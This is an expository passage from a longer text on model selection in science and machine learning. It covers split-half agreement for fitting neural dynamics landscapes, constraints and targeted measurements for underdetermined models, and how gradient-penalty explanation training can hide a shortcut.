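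Choosing the landscape with the best held-out score gave unreliable results. The chosen landscape matched the true one on some simulated data sets but had false features on others. The held-out spikes also contain noise, and when scores are nearly tied, that noise determines which model scores best.

Their alternative relies on the fact that true features are the same in every sample while noise differs. They divided the data into halves and trained a model on each, which produced two series of landscapes. The two series cannot be compared step by step, because the same feature may appear early in one and late in the other. Genkin and Engel therefore matched landscapes by complexity, which they defined through the entropy of the paths that the hidden state follows. For data from a system in equilibrium it is

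M = ∫ Φ′(x)² e^(−Φ(x)) dx.

A flat landscape has a complexity of 0. One of Genkin and Engel's starting landscapes, a single smooth valley, has a complexity of π², or about 10, and two half-width copies of that valley side by side have about 39. Landscapes of equal complexity fitted to the two halves of the data overlapped closely until all the true features were present, then diverged as each began to fit the noise in its own half. The method selects the most complex pair that still agree. Genkin and Engel counted a pair as agreeing if they differed by no more than 0.01 on a measure that is zero for identical models.

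They compared the two ways of choosing in 270 simulations, ten for each combination of three types of landscape (with one, two or three valleys), three levels of noise and three amounts of data.

| Spikes in the data | Choice by agreement between halves | Choice by held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| About 200,000 | Usually a good fit | Usually a good fit |
| About 20,000 | Reliable for one or two valleys, tends to miss features with three | Can add false features |
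| About 2,000 | Often misses features, even in simple landscapes | Can add false features |

The agreement method therefore tends to miss real features. This error is safer for someone claiming that a feature exists, but a model without the third valley is still a partially correct solution. Finding a valley in both halves is good evidence that it is real, but not finding one means little when data are scarce.

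Genkin and Engel also applied the method to recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, where activity switches irregularly between vigorous and faint. Earlier models left it unclear whether the neurons fluctuate around one state or jump between two. The landscapes with the best held-out scores differed from one part of the data to another. The landscapes chosen by agreement had two valleys and were consistent across recording channels, which supports the idea that the neurons jump between two states.

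### Features that agree and are still wrong

The method can fail on real data. In a larger application, *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025) studied monkeys deciding whether a checkerboard had more red or green squares. They fitted a separate model to each of 216 neurons, splitting the data into odd- and even-numbered trials. They judged 184 of the fits to be good, and 168 of these had a landscape with a single barrier in every condition.

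The other 32 fits failed in three ways. For 10 neurons, the two halves gave landscapes that sloped towards different choices, so the method stopped early and selected a model that was too simple. This failure is easy to notice. For 21 neurons, the selected landscape sloped towards the same choice whatever the monkey saw. The two halves gave consistent results for these neurons, and the models were about as complex as the good ones, but they captured a general trend in the activity and missed the weak signal of the decision.

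The remaining neuron had an overfitted model, and so did one group of neurons from each monkey. These models had firing rates of hundreds of spikes per second and predicted reaction times of about 10 milliseconds, whereas the monkeys took about 500. They scored about as well on held-out data as on training data, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the overfitting. Genkin and colleagues recognised it from the implausible values.

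A wrong assumption in the analysis is more dangerous, because it affects every sample in the same way. *Learning non-stationary Langevin dynamics from stochastic observations of latent trajectories* (Genkin, Hughes and Engel, 2021) simulated decisions in which each trial ends as soon as the hidden state reaches one of two boundaries. The true landscape was a straight slope. When the calculation left out the fact that every trial ends at a boundary, the fitted landscape had a large barrier near one end. This false landscape had a higher likelihood under the faulty calculation than the true one, so more data would not have removed the barrier.

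They did not check whether two halves of the data would agree on the barrier. Since the assumption, not noise, creates the barrier, both halves would probably contain it, and the agreement method would accept it as a true feature. In *How to figure out what you don't know*, an account from the researchers' institution, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, Michalowski cautions that the approach won't suit every situation and quotes Genkin's advice: "We should check every assumption we have."

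Missing states cause the same problem. If the engineer divides the pipe records into halves, the second flow is twice the first in both, so two models trained from zero weights will both end up with the weights (0.6, 1.2). Comparing samples separates true features from random noise only if the samples contain states that would reveal a false feature.

### Constraints, simplicity and new measurements

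Instead of describing the set of good models, researchers can try to make it smaller. For the pipes, the main options give these results.

| What the engineer adds to the records | Possible values of w₁ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Any |
| Sum of squared weights at most 5 | −1 to 2.2 |
| The same limit, and no negative weights | 0 to 2.2 |
| Smallest sum of squared weights | 0.6 |
| Smallest sum of absolute weights | 0 |
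| Outflow must equal total inflow | 1 |
| One noise-free measurement at (1, 0) | 1 |

Requiring that extra water never reduces the outflow fixes the sign of w₁ but allows a wide range of sizes. Conservation of water is a much stronger physical constraint and leaves nothing undetermined. Each constraint is safe only if it is true of the real pipes, and a leak at the junction would make the second one false.

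A preference for simplicity always produces an answer, but the two versions in the table give different answers, both wrong, and the engineer cannot tell from the records which version to use. A stricter limit can also give false confidence. If the engineer lowers the limit on the sum of the squared weights from 5 to 1.9, the range of w₁ shrinks to between 0.32 and 0.88, which excludes the correct law because its squared weights add up to 2. Simplicity is more useful when there is independent reason to expect it, as with the short formulas of basic physics.

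New data can correct a mistaken expectation, which neither of the other options can do. The choice of measurement matters enormously. Every model that fits the records predicts an outflow of

w₁(a − b/2) + 1.5b

when the flows are a and b. With meter noise of 0.1, a single measurement therefore determines w₁ with a typical error of 0.1/|a − b/2|. At (1, 0) that error is 0.1. At (1, 1.9), close to the existing records, it is 2, and the engineer would need 400 measurements there to match one at (1, 0). At (1, 2) no number of measurements would help. The best state to measure is the one where the surviving models disagree most, which is also how Ashhab recommended choosing between candidate formulas.

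The method still depends on the class of models. If all the candidates are linear, their disagreements will not reveal a state in which the real pipes behave nonlinearly, so it is wise to take a few measurements elsewhere as well. Some states, such as next century's weather, cannot be measured, so climate researchers have to rely on physical constraints or on detailed simulations of those states.

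If no new data are available, a second criterion can still help researchers choose a model from the set. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* mentions interpretability, fairness and robustness as examples. For a frictionless pendulum, energy drift is the obvious criterion. Kemunto and colleagues found that the drift varied widely between training runs, so a researcher could train many networks, run each for 16 periods and keep the one whose energy drifts least. But the pool has to contain a good model. Only 5 of the 100 networks that Cybiński and colleagues trained on clean chains also worked on disordered ones, so a pool of ten would have had about a 60% chance of containing none.

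### Training against a rejected explanation

An expert who dislikes a model's explanation can also try to change it through training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed this in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). The expert marks the inputs that should not matter, and the loss includes a penalty for depending on them. In a simple form,

loss = prediction error + λ Σ (∂f/∂xⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over the marked inputs in the training examples. Among models that fit equally well, training then favours those with small slopes for the marked inputs. The penalty is a soft constraint, and it acts only at the points where the program calculates the slopes.

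This leaves room for a model to satisfy the penalty without changing its behaviour. Take the hospital tag that Adebayo and colleagues added to some of their X-rays, and let t be 1 if the tag is present and 0 if it is absent. Suppose a network's output depends on the tag through

g(t) = 3t² − 2t³.

The slope is 6t(1 − t), which is zero at both t = 0 and t = 1. Every training image has one of these two values, so the penalty is zero and a map of the slopes would show no dependence on the tag. Yet adding the tag changes g from 0 to 1, so the network still uses the shortcut even though the explanation now looks right. To detect this, a researcher has to add or remove the tag and run the network again, without relying on the kind of explanation that the training penalised.

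A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so the penalty changes its behaviour, but the new behaviour can also be wrong. If an expert distrusts the sensor on the first pipe and penalises its slope, training moves the model towards (0, 1.5). Because the two flows always rise together, this model can use the second flow in place of the first and still fit every record, but it predicts no outflow when only the first pipe is open.

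Researchers can use this tendency to get a more varied sample of good models by penalising each input in turn and checking whether the network still fits. For the pipes, penalising the first input gives the weights (0, 1.5), and penalising the second gives (3, 0). For the input (1, 0), these two models predict outflows of 0 and 3. A thousand runs with small random starting weights would not have revealed this disagreement.
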